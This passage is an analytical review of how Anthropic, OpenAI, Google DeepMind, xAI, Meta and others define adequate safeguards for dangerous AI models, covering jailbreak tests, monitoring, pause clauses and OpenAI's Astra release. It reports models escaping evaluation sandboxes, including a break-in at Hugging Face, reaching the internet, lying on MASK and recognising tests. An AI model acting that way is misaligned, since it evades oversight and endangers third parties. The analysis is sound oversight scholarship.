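Neither promise applies in the case Anthropic worries about most, where the leading companies are close together and one of them is careless. They also don't apply to a model that is dangerous only because it could help people make weapons.

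The collective action argument is serious, because a company that stops alone may well achieve little. But it concerns whether to go ahead with inadequate safeguards, and is not a reason to leave "adequate" undefined. Anthropic could publish a pass mark, report that its safeguards had missed it, and explain that it was releasing the model because competitors had done the same.

The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that estimates the risk remaining after its safeguards and explains why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Earlier versions had no such requirement. Readers can now see the company's reasoning and disagree with it, but they still have no figure set in advance to hold the company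 to.

### Four more revisions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four more times over the following months. Version 3.1, dated 2 April, clarified that the company could still pause when the policy didn't require it. Version 3.2, later that month, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to still be in force.

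Two of these versions also changed the threshold for automated AI research. Version 3.1 specified that AI would have to double the pace of overall progress, and that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't be enough. Under version 3.4, the threshold also isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic says that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

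The reasoning is coherent, but the definition also determines which models cross the threshold and so count as "highly capable". Each time Anthropic narrows the definition, there are fewer models for which it has promised to delay or, if it publishes a heavily redacted Risk Report, to obtain an outside review. In September, two months after the last revision, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer. His remark suggests that the company was still settling the definition as its models approached the threshold, though it doesn't show that the company moved the threshold to avoid crossing it.

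Anthropic has come closer to an early criterion in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals introduced by version 3.0. The goals are public targets, not binding commitments, and the company says it will try not to weaken one merely because it can't reach it. In February 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic set a goal of building a method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters. By 1 January 2027, the method had to match or beat the combined efforts of all participants in its bug bounty programme. A report would include a judgement of whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate".

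Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October, after comparing its automated attack system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. The company had fixed the target, the deadline and the kind of evidence months before it had the result. It hadn't fixed how to decide whether one set of jailbreaks was more substantial than another, so it had some freedom in judging the result. The goal also concerned the quality of the test and didn't set a pass mark for the safeguards.

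### The pauses of 2026

Amodei announced two delays on 30 November 2026, one to training and one to release. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident prompted this. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

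The release pause is the best evidence so far that Anthropic doesn't simply fit its standards to its safeguards. The existing filters failed the standard it applied, whatever that was, and it delayed launches to its own detriment in the same month as its record stock market debut. Version 3.4 of its policy didn't clearly require the delay. The policy requires filters to be at least as good as the original ASL-3 ones, and it commits Anthropic to delays only for highly capable models in the two situations above.

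The policy may not cover the danger that led to the pause. Johnson reports that Amodei was concerned about misuse and unauthorised actions such as hacking. In 2025, Anthropic listed cyberattacks as a danger for which it would work out a threshold and safeguards in a later version, but version 3.4 has no threshold for them.

Amodei's phrase implies that a standard exists, but Johnson quotes no test, pass mark or date that would end the release pause. The company may have one in writing internally. The training delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The company will judge at that point whether it is satisfied.

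In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes legislation to slow the most advanced AI development. Ortutay reports that he favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This resembles the promise Anthropic made on its own in 2023, but it would also apply to competitors, which fits the company's view that no developer should have to stop alone. As with that promise, somebody would have to define how much improvement corresponds to a given capability.

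Other critics want a much longer halt. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but argues that reducing risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. On that view, six weeks is far too short, whatever standard the filters meet.

If Anthropic resumes general release without publishing its standard, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the filters improved or the company accepted weaker protection. Anthropic already has an automated attack system that can test the failed filters and their replacements on the same tasks with the same effort. Before testing the new filters, it could publish the old ones' score and the score required to end the pause, or a hash of both if the figures would help attackers. The evaluators now embedded at Anthropic, including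 METR, could confirm that the tests were the same.

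## A standard left unwritten until a model reached it: OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI took a simpler approach than Anthropic to safeguards it couldn't yet describe. Its framework defines Critical as the top level of dangerous capability but doesn't set a safeguard standard for it. If a model reached that level, OpenAI would stop development until it had written the standard. The company first had to apply this rule in August 2026, to a model called Astra.

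### The halt clause

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. According to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*, the company was to test models for dangerous capabilities with and without their mitigations. Another commentary, *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, approved of separate thresholds for deployment and further training. The framework therefore set a crude standard for safeguards, which had to bring the protected model's capability score down to a permitted level.

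OpenAI dropped that method in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes it as flawed. A protected model may refuse every question in a capability test and still be vulnerable to a jailbreak. For each way a model could cause severe harm, OpenAI now chooses safeguards, a method for measuring how well each works, and "an efficacy threshold".

The framework provides for efficacy thresholds, which are the pass marks that most companies leave out of their criteria. But it gives no figures for them, and OpenAI chooses them separately for each deployment, when it usually has a finished model. The results go into an internal Safeguards Report. The framework's list of what that report should cover includes how well the safeguards work and what risk remains, but doesn't mention the thresholds.

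Safeguards for High capability must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. An appendix lists possible measures of their success, such as how often red-teamers succeed with given resources, how quickly OpenAI fixes a new jailbreak, and whether testers can open a certain number of accounts undetected. It sets no passing scores, and its examples cover only High capability.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a goal. The only safeguard guideline for this level is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified standards adequate for Critical. OpenAI added that it had no such model and expected to update the framework again before it had one.

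A commitment to halt training was stronger than simply naming a level, because a company that stops training a model loses time and money. But the halt ends when OpenAI specifies a standard, and the framework doesn't require it to publish that standard, have an outsider approve it, or make it demanding. SaferAI has criticised the clause.

A separate sentence limits this freedom somewhat by requiring safeguards at Critical to sufficiently minimise the risk during development as well as after release, so an empty standard wouldn't comply. However, OpenAI also uses the phrase "sufficiently minimise" for High, and the company's leadership decides what satisfies it. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but leadership appoints its members and can decide without it. The board can reverse leadership's decisions.

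OpenAI had some warning that it would need the missing standard. In February 2026 it deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, six months before it had to ask whether Astra was Critical. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, it had published the steps it was taking to prepare. It made no similar update to the framework for Critical cyber capability.

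### From finding to release in 27 days

That summer, during a hacking evaluation, a different unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was still tightening its research security when the first Astra results came in.

On 7 August, OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), having concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. The company introduced stricter controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the weights, and paused any Astra work that didn't yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra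 model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI still intended to release the model eventually.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave a longer account. The company said it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run and many other Astra workloads were still on hold, while smaller training runs continued. The company also said it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite, prompted by models approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI was therefore still planning the update it had expected to make before any model reached those thresholds.

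OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that the model's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk for release. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, along with its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a long account of the model's tests and safeguards.

The capability finding was well supported. In a test against a widely used browser, Astra found unknown flaws and built a working attack after 29 hours. OpenAI's experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some security protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. The outside firm Irregular reported a more mixed result, in which attacks succeeded on real browsers and phones but not on fully hardened targets.

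### Whether this was the promised halt

The answer depends partly on when the halt clause applied. Read strictly, it covers a model that has reached Critical, and OpenAI didn't conclude that its model had done so until 1 September. By then it had introduced new safeguards, so it could argue that no halt was due. But "cannot rule it out" is usually treated as a finding that the model has the capability. The framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had committed to pausing development at the Critical threshold to allow time to work out further mitigations.

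If the clause applied from 7 August, OpenAI only partly followed it. The company stopped the work that fell short of its new controls and let the rest continue. Letting work continue would be consistent with the clause if OpenAI had already specified the Critical standard, because the clause requires a halt only until the standard is specified. On 18 August, however, OpenAI wrote that it had defined its stronger security requirements over the weeks since the Hugging Face incident and had only started to implement them.

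The two-week pause was probably not the promised halt. OpenAI described it in the past tense on 18 August, so it had probably begun by 4 August, before the company reached its finding about Astra. On 1 September OpenAI linked the pause to the Hugging Face incident and the need to harden its training systems.

The delay to the large run, which was for future versions of Astra, is a better match. The delay lasted at least three weeks after the finding. OpenAI published its security requirements on 18 August and restarted the run ten days later, once they were in place, so in this case it described a standard before resuming work. One requirement is fairly testable: a break-in at a single workload or supporting service must not by itself open a route to the internet or other internal networks. A red team could show that OpenAI had failed to meet it.

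The order of events is much less favourable for release. The closest thing to a public Critical standard is a passage in OpenAI's 1 September announcement, where the company also said that Astra's safeguards were good enough. Nobody outside the company could therefore read the standard before learning that the safeguards had passed. The passage requires safeguards to "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in critical systems or attacking hardened targets from start to finish. It also requires them to rapidly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own.

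Set against the seven parts of a full criterion, the published material looks like this:

| Part | What OpenAI had published by 3 September | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to be prevented | Attacks on hardened critical systems, by a user or by the model itself; scenarios include a self-spreading exploit and a major intrusion into the financial system | System card |
| Measure | Several, including refusal rates and how much hacking ability a jailbreak unlocks | System card |
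| Pass mark | Risk "sufficiently" minimised | Framework |
| Test procedure | Known jailbreaks, automated searches for new ones, and four outside red-team firms | System card |
| Evidence required | A Safeguards Report, with a public summary | Framework and system card |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Framework |
| What happens on failure | The group can request more testing, stronger safeguards or different release conditions | Framework |

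The parts of the standard that OpenAI fixed in 2025 would suit any model in any category. The parts specific to a model with Critical hacking ability appear in the system card, published on release day, though the company may have written them internally some weeks earlier. OpenAI describes the public text as a summary of a fuller Safeguards Report and says the summary omits details that could help attackers. Its framework requires it to set efficacy thresholds, but it hasn't published them or the date it chose them, and neither would obviously help an attacker. OpenAI could have settled the question of timing by publishing a dated hash of the internal report.

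### The figures OpenAI offered

On 1 September, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not announce a refusal rate that Astra had to reach, then or earlier.

According to the system card, other AI models wrote the jailbreaks after being instructed to defeat past GPT models. OpenAI then ran this fixed set of prompts against Astra without the filters used in the public service. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used to produce training data.

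OpenAI acknowledges that earlier models score badly partly because the prompts were designed to defeat them. The 59 percent is therefore a poor baseline, and the gap between the two models probably overstates the improvement a new attacker would face. A fairer comparison would use new attacks aimed at each model. OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that adapt over several messages, and reports that Astra resisted them better than earlier models did. When the attacker is allowed ten attacks in that test, a model succeeds only if it withstands all ten.

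A pass mark would have mattered because Astra's score is close to several plausible ones. The 95 percent confidence range for the score runs from 88.4 to 94.4 percent. Astra would have passed if OpenAI had required the whole range to lie above 85 percent, but failed if the threshold had been 90 percent.

The 91.5 percent looks less reassuring next to the other categories in the same test. Astra refused 94.7 to 98.3 percent of jailbreaks about biology and violence. Its lowest score was in cybersecurity, the only area where OpenAI rated it Critical.

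Doing better than the last model is also a weak standard when the new model is more dangerous. The share of these jailbreaks that got through fell from 41 to 8.5 percent, a factor of about 4.8. Even if the share of harm that got past the safeguards fell by the same factor, the residual risk would have risen if Astra without safeguards were more than 4.8 times as dangerous as its predecessor. The system card doesn't include an estimate of that ratio. Irregular's tests suggest a large increase in ability, since Astra solved 86 of 226 attack challenges and Sol solved 34, but these counts can't be converted into an amount of risk.

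OpenAI came closer to a real acceptance test in its red-teaming. Four private firms tried to jailbreak Astra through an interface that showed which layer of the safeguards had stopped each attempt, information an ordinary attacker wouldn't have. OpenAI graded each jailbreak on how many forbidden topics it opened up, then on how much of Astra's hacking ability remained. It measured that ability with ExploitBench, a set of tasks that involve turning known software flaws into attacks. This was a sensible choice because Astra scores 100 percent on ExploitBench without safeguards, so a low score after a jailbreak is unlikely to mean that the model lacked the ability.

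None of the four firms found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The system card doesn't give the severity cutoffs, the number of testers or the hours they worked, so readers can't tell how much weight to give this result. If each firm counts as one trial, as Kaur counts an expert who learns from each attempt, four trials without a success give a 95 percent upper bound of about 53 percent on the chance that a similar firm would succeed. The true chance may be far lower, and the firms' hours and logs might show that.

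OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. The company added mitigations and kept testing them. OpenAI doesn't explain whether it counted those jailbreaks as a failure, a question that registering the test beforehand would have settled. When OpenAI announced on 1 September that the safeguards were sufficient, it was still running a new wave of red-teaming and working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

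To assess the danger that Astra might act on its own, OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave models the hardest hacking tasks and a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving them. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to break in during 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. It would have been useful to decide beforehand how many tests without a break-in attempt were enough.

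Different tests can also give very different scores for the same model. OpenAI measured a safe response rate of 99.8 percent on the most severe biological requests. The nonprofit SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on a different set of requests and found that it refused 82.9 percent of those it should have refused. SecureBio has noted that answers a model doesn't refuse can vary greatly in risk, so the lower figure doesn't mean that 17 percent of requests led to dangerous help. But if the pass mark had been 95 percent, Astra would have passed OpenAI's test and failed SecureBio's.

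OpenAI already sets thresholds in advance for capabilities. Its framework calls for "indicative thresholds", levels of performance that suggest a model may be dangerous. On a set of virology questions, for example, the threshold is 31 percent, the estimated score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 56 percent. Anyone can compare the two numbers, dispute the choice of experts and check whether OpenAI moved the threshold for the next model. The Preparedness section of the system card gives several such thresholds for biological capability, but its text gives no equivalent for any safeguard.

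### What OpenAI did tighten

OpenAI has a reasonable answer to some of this, because it accepted delays, raised its requirements and released Astra under tighter limits than its previous models. Fortune reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns. The company said the cost and delay to its research were great.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI also learned things that a standard written in April 2025 might well have left out. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that monitoring hadn't covered the model that broke into Hugging Face, because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then required monitoring of all training and evaluation with tools for models at Sol's level or above, and of all use of Astra with tools. It also required encryption of Astra's weights and alignment tests that a model must pass before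 staff can use it widely. Some existing workloads failed the new security rules and stayed paused, which is good evidence that OpenAI didn't simply write those rules to fit what it already had.

OpenAI limited what Astra will do for public users. Under the standard settings, the model completed only 2.4 percent of a set of tasks that involve building a demonstration attack, a routine part of defensive security work. It completed 92 percent for vetted users on a programme called Daybreak Blue. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. The default settings are strict enough to frustrate legitimate researchers, and a company determined to release the model whatever the risk might have made them looser.

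The restrictions show that OpenAI took the danger seriously, but not how much risk remains. According to the system card, an attacker might steal a vetted user's account or assemble an attack from requests that look harmless individually. A sufficient standard would have to set a limit on how often such attempts succeed.

OpenAI also hadn't published a minimum standard for how easy its models must be to monitor. It relies on monitoring as a second layer of defence against harmful actions by the model, yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. The company judged the release acceptable because Astra is also better behaved in its tests. That judgement may be right, but without a published minimum, a reader can't tell how much further monitorability could fall before OpenAI would hold a model back.

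Outside criticism in August focused on this lack of anything to measure. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* argued that the only number anyone could hold OpenAI to was 20 percent, the extra computing its new monitoring uses. Like Anthropic's target for security staff, that figure measures effort.

The criticism is slightly too harsh. OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the work if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An auditor could check both figures against the logs. But a model could still act for up to an hour after the first flag, and OpenAI hasn't explained why an hour is short enough for a model that can build attacks on hardened systems.

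According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, weeks before the finding about Astra. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the report is right, OpenAI broke up the team best placed to write the standard shortly before the standard was due.

### The framework that hasn't arrived

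OpenAI stopped work again soon after releasing Astra. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines on technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation.

OpenAI now believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines recommend this change in timing, which is useful because a company that follows it has to make its safety argument before it trains further, rather than when a finished model is waiting for release. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and expects the guidelines to change as it learns. It was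 still working on a framework to codify them. For now the guidelines are voluntary, and OpenAI can revise them before the next run.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes practices already in operation. It covers three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and release to the public. A model needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and that training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

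These commitments are easier to check than anything OpenAI published in August, because an auditor can verify whether a training job has an internet connection and can time a shutdown. OpenAI also announced them before its next models existed, so they were set in advance for those models. But the 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, so they exclude the time needed to notice the danger and decide to shut down. The figure also describes a system OpenAI had already built, and the company might have chosen a different limit if it had started from how quickly a model could do serious damage. Neither commitment covers how well a released model must resist misuse.

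OpenAI doesn't appear to have published its new Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. The latest entries on OpenAI's *Safety* news page in early November included a tool for stopping AI workloads and the launch of GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, but no new framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, is a separate document about compliance with Californian and European law. The company has proposed that developers adopt shared thresholds, starting with how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not specify how a model would pass.

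Astra's safeguards are now likely to influence whatever standard comes next. OpenAI knows how they scored, has released a model with them, and would find it awkward to publish a requirement that they don't meet.

In biology, OpenAI still has time to set the standard before a model reaches the Critical level. None of Astra's scores crossed the indicative thresholds for Critical biological capability. One came fairly close: on predicting how well altered virus shells package genetic material, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI says it has begun to prepare for that level by working through possible attacks with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists, and that it is considering which safeguards to add. The April 2025 clause still applies, so if a model reached the threshold now, the clause would again require OpenAI to halt until it had specified a standard.

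## How the other company frameworks specify adequate safeguards

Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon all promise not to release a model with dangerous capabilities until its safeguards are adequate. They differ in how fully they have defined "adequate" in advance.

Four of the five companies revised their frameworks in 2026. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) dates from February, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* from 7 April and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from 17 April. The current framework of xAI (2026), the developer of Grok, took effect on 30 June. Amazon appears to still use its 2025 text.

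| | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Residual risk; refusal rates and jailbreak resistance as examples | Refusal rate on a biology test, plus two behaviour tests | Unnamed benchmarks | Risk rating after safeguards | Whether attackers can reliably draw out the capability |
| Pass mark | "Acceptable" | Figures for biology and behaviour, called illustrative; none for hacking | "Acceptable", with a safety margin | Low or medium | Risk "adequately" mitigated |
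| Test procedure | In outline | In outline; attackers matched to the type of release | In outline | Repeat of the capability assessment | In outline |
| Decision-maker | An unnamed "governance function" | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | None named | Governance section covers the deployment decision | Senior leadership |
| If safeguards fail | No external release | No release | No release; may restrict features or reassess | Pause in development and deployment | No release until the company adds safeguards |
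| Fixed before a capability finding? | Process and recommended security, but no pass mark | Not publicly for its first model under the framework; yes for later ones | Figures in 2025, none now | Rating scale, in words | Process only |

All five companies have a consequence for failure, but only Meta currently publishes figures that would show that safeguards had failed.

Microsoft has the firmest rule for inadequate safeguards, because it must pause development as well as release if it can't bring a model down to low or medium risk, and the pause lasts until its mitigations improve. But the risk ratings rely on verbal descriptions, which Microsoft prefers for their flexibility while the science is immature. The re-test also resembles a method that OpenAI dropped from its first framework because a good result on a capability test doesn't show that a model resists jailbreaks. Microsoft reduces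 this problem by including adversarial testing in its assessments and asking testers to account for the resources real attackers would have.

When a model crosses a capability threshold, Amazon's evaluation team reports to senior leadership, which then reviews the planned safeguards and how the company will measure them. Amazon therefore approves its acceptance test after finding the capability, though apparently before it has results from testing the safeguards. The same leaders later use those results to decide whether to launch.

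### Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind's framework centres on critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a risk of severe harm. In April the company added lower "tracked" levels for some risks. Before external release, a model at a tracked or critical level needs a residual risk assessment, and one at a critical level also needs a safety case.

Google DeepMind's framework requires staff to develop safeguards, test them, estimate the residual risk and, for a critical level, write the safety case before an "appropriate governance function" decides whether the risk is acceptable. It doesn't specify who sits on this body or how much risk the body may accept. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April revision, considers the update an improvement overall but calls its new governance section thin and criticises its reliance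 on internal judgement.

Google DeepMind says it can't always anticipate which safeguards will suit future models, so it may choose them when a model reaches the relevant capability level. This is a good reason to leave the choice of safeguards open, but a much weaker reason to leave the acceptable level of risk open, because how much harm the public should have to bear doesn't depend on which safeguards exist.

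The assessment may also consider other companies' models. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may conclude that its own release adds little risk. Suppose Google DeepMind's safeguards would let 10 of every 100 would-be attackers succeed. If no comparable model is available, the release adds ten successful attacks. If 9 of those 10 attackers could succeed with the rival's model, the release adds only one, so safeguards that would otherwise fail the assessment might pass.

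This is a fair way to estimate what one company's decision changes. But nobody can fix the resulting standard in advance, because it depends on what rivals release in the meantime. Rivals can use the same reasoning, so one company's weak safeguards can help justify another's. Google DeepMind could limit this by setting a pass mark for total risk and reporting the comparison separately, so readers could see when a model had passed only because of a rival.

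The criteria for security against theft look more definite. The framework recommends a level on RAND's scale for each critical capability: slightly above level 2 for weapons and hacking, level 3 for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, and level 4 for AI that can fully automate it. However, the company can accept a lower level if it judges its security adequate, for instance because it matches what others apply to similar models. It can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

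Google DeepMind gives itself time to set a criterion early. It defines "alert thresholds" below the critical levels, and reaching one triggers a closer assessment and a response plan. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry on a site that tracks company documents, reports that this model reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level. At that point the company knows it may soon need adequate safeguards but hasn't yet made the finding that requires them. It could set the criterion then, but the framework doesn't require it to.

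### xAI's pass marks

xAI is the clearest example of a company that published numbers early. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from February of that year, left benchmarks and thresholds for misuse to a later version. In August, xAI (2025) replaced the draft with a full framework containing two pass marks, and xAI (2025) kept both in a December revision:

- **Misuse:** the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.
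- **Loss of control:** the model must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test that compares what a model states under pressure to lie with what it states when asked neutrally.

Both of xAI's thresholds were specific enough for a model to fail. Some of the work behind the first also had a sound basis, since xAI built the questions with SecureBio and consulted outside experts on which steps towards a weapon to block. But xAI did not explain how it chose either threshold.

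The 1-in-20 mark may be far too lax. If each request has a 5 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker has a better than even chance of getting an answer within 14 requests. Even if we generously assume that a 5 percent answer rate prevents 95 percent of the harm, the mark is strict enough only if the risk without safeguards is at most 20 times the company's risk tolerance. xAI stated neither quantity. In setting the mark, it also did not specify the number of questions or whether anyone would try jailbreaks.

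A more basic problem with the MASK threshold is that MASK measures the wrong thing. The test has some relevance because, as xAI points out, dishonesty could make a model harder to control. But a model that never lies on MASK might still disable its monitoring or copy its own weights if it had the chance. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch newsletter, argues that the test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. Even if MASK were a good measure, a 50% limit on lying would be hard to defend. xAI also warned that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

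xAI then made an exception for Grok Code Fast 1, which had apparently missed the framework's MASK threshold. The same critic's LessWrong version of the post quotes xAI as writing that the model's MASK results didn't "currently pose serious concerns", because it was meant for coding and not general use. The framework contained no exception for coding models. xAI might have been right that dishonesty matters less in a coding assistant. If so, it could have limited the threshold to general assistants before it had the results.

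The test changed too. By April 2026, xAI was using a modified version of MASK, according to its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). A modified test can be better than the original, but the same limit of one in two may be stricter or looser on it. Comparing the new score with the old limit would require knowing how the change affected results.

xAI's June 2026 framework contains neither pass mark and no longer names its benchmarks. It refers to "risk acceptance criteria" for each risk but doesn't state them, and the final decision rests partly on overall judgement. xAI doesn't explain in the framework why it dropped the figures, though much of the new text follows the terminology of a European code of practice.

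The same June revision describes a greater danger from hacking, saying that frontier models can already give attackers meaningful help with planning and carrying out hacking campaigns. In December, xAI had relied on basic refusals because outside tests placed its models below a human professional. The old thresholds didn't cover hacking, and they were weak enough that dropping them may have reduced protection only slightly. But they were the only figures outsiders could use to find that a model had failed.

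### Meta's illustrative figures

Meta now has the most specific criteria of the five. For biological weapons, its main example uses BioTIER, a set of requests for potentially dangerous information. A model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time, and at least 40 percent of the time against each attack in a typical collection of jailbreaks. Meta also sets criteria for behaviour, but only for models that reach certain capability checkpoints, such as completing software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours. These models must score at least 40 percent on MASK and at most 50 percent on Agentic Misalignment, which tests whether a model acting on its own misbehaves in staged situations, for instance to avoid being shut down.

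Meta calls these figures illustrative and doesn't derive them from a risk tolerance. Under the 40 percent figure, a jailbreak could succeed on up to 60 percent of dangerous requests. But Meta says it may raise the BioTIER marks for riskier models. It also withholds certain tests from the teams that train its models, which makes it harder to tune a model to pass them.

Meta first used the new framework on Muse Spark. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced both the framework and the model's safety report on 8 April. That report, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, found that without safeguards the model probably reached the "high risk" category for chemical and biological weapons. Meta may have chosen its acceptance criteria before it had the test results, but it had not published the criteria by then. They were public before the finding for the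 next model, which Meta assessed in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) in July.

| Test and pass mark | Muse Spark, April | Muse Spark 1.1, July | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested by Meta in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER, at least 80 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 59.2 |
| MASK, at least 40 | 89.1 | 95.7 | 44.1 |
| Agentic Misalignment, at most 50 | 47.7 | 1.1 | 51.4 |

Muse Spark passed the first two marks easily and came in 2.3 points under the third, which was 50 percent. On that third test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Outsiders would expect a mark just above Muse Spark's score if Meta had fitted the mark to the model. But 50 percent is also an obvious round number, and the two easy passes suggest that Meta didn't fit every mark to its results. A record of the marks dated before the tests would show which explanation is right.

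The marks also differ in strictness. The BioTIER mark would have excluded some leading models, including Gemini and GPT-5.4, which scored 75.4. All four models in Meta's April comparison would have passed the MASK mark. If Meta's score is the share of cases in which the model doesn't lie, that mark is even looser than xAI's, because a model could lie 60 percent of the time and pass.

By July the Agentic Misalignment score had fallen to 1.1. The model might have become much better behaved, or it might have recognised the test. In April the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that Muse Spark showed more awareness of being tested than any model it had observed, and Meta found signs that this had affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. Version 1.1 then scored 55.1 on a test of situational awareness, up from 29.3. A company that chooses a public test in advance therefore needs a way to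 check that the test still works, such as new scenarios that the model can't have seen.

Meta's framework defines dangerous hacking ability much more precisely than it defines adequate safeguards. A model that solves at least 75 percent of simple challenges in any category, with ten tries at each, must face harder tests and provisionally counts as high risk. The safeguards must only make the model "consistently" refuse dangerous requests or answer them in a low-risk way. In July Meta couldn't rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 was high risk for hacking. In three tests of misuse, attackers succeeded on 2.8 to 6.9 percent of attempts, and they succeeded far more often against most rival models. Meta released the model, but without a pass mark, readers can't tell whether 6.9 percent was well below the acceptable limit or close to it.

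The April revision also removed the default ban on models that reach a threshold. At the critical level, "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations", and at the high level, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". The revision made the thresholds easier to reach, too. A model now counts if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, whereas the main test used to be whether it could uniquely enable one. Meta promises to justify changes in its change log, but the log describes the removal of the ban without giving a reason.

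### SaferAI's grades

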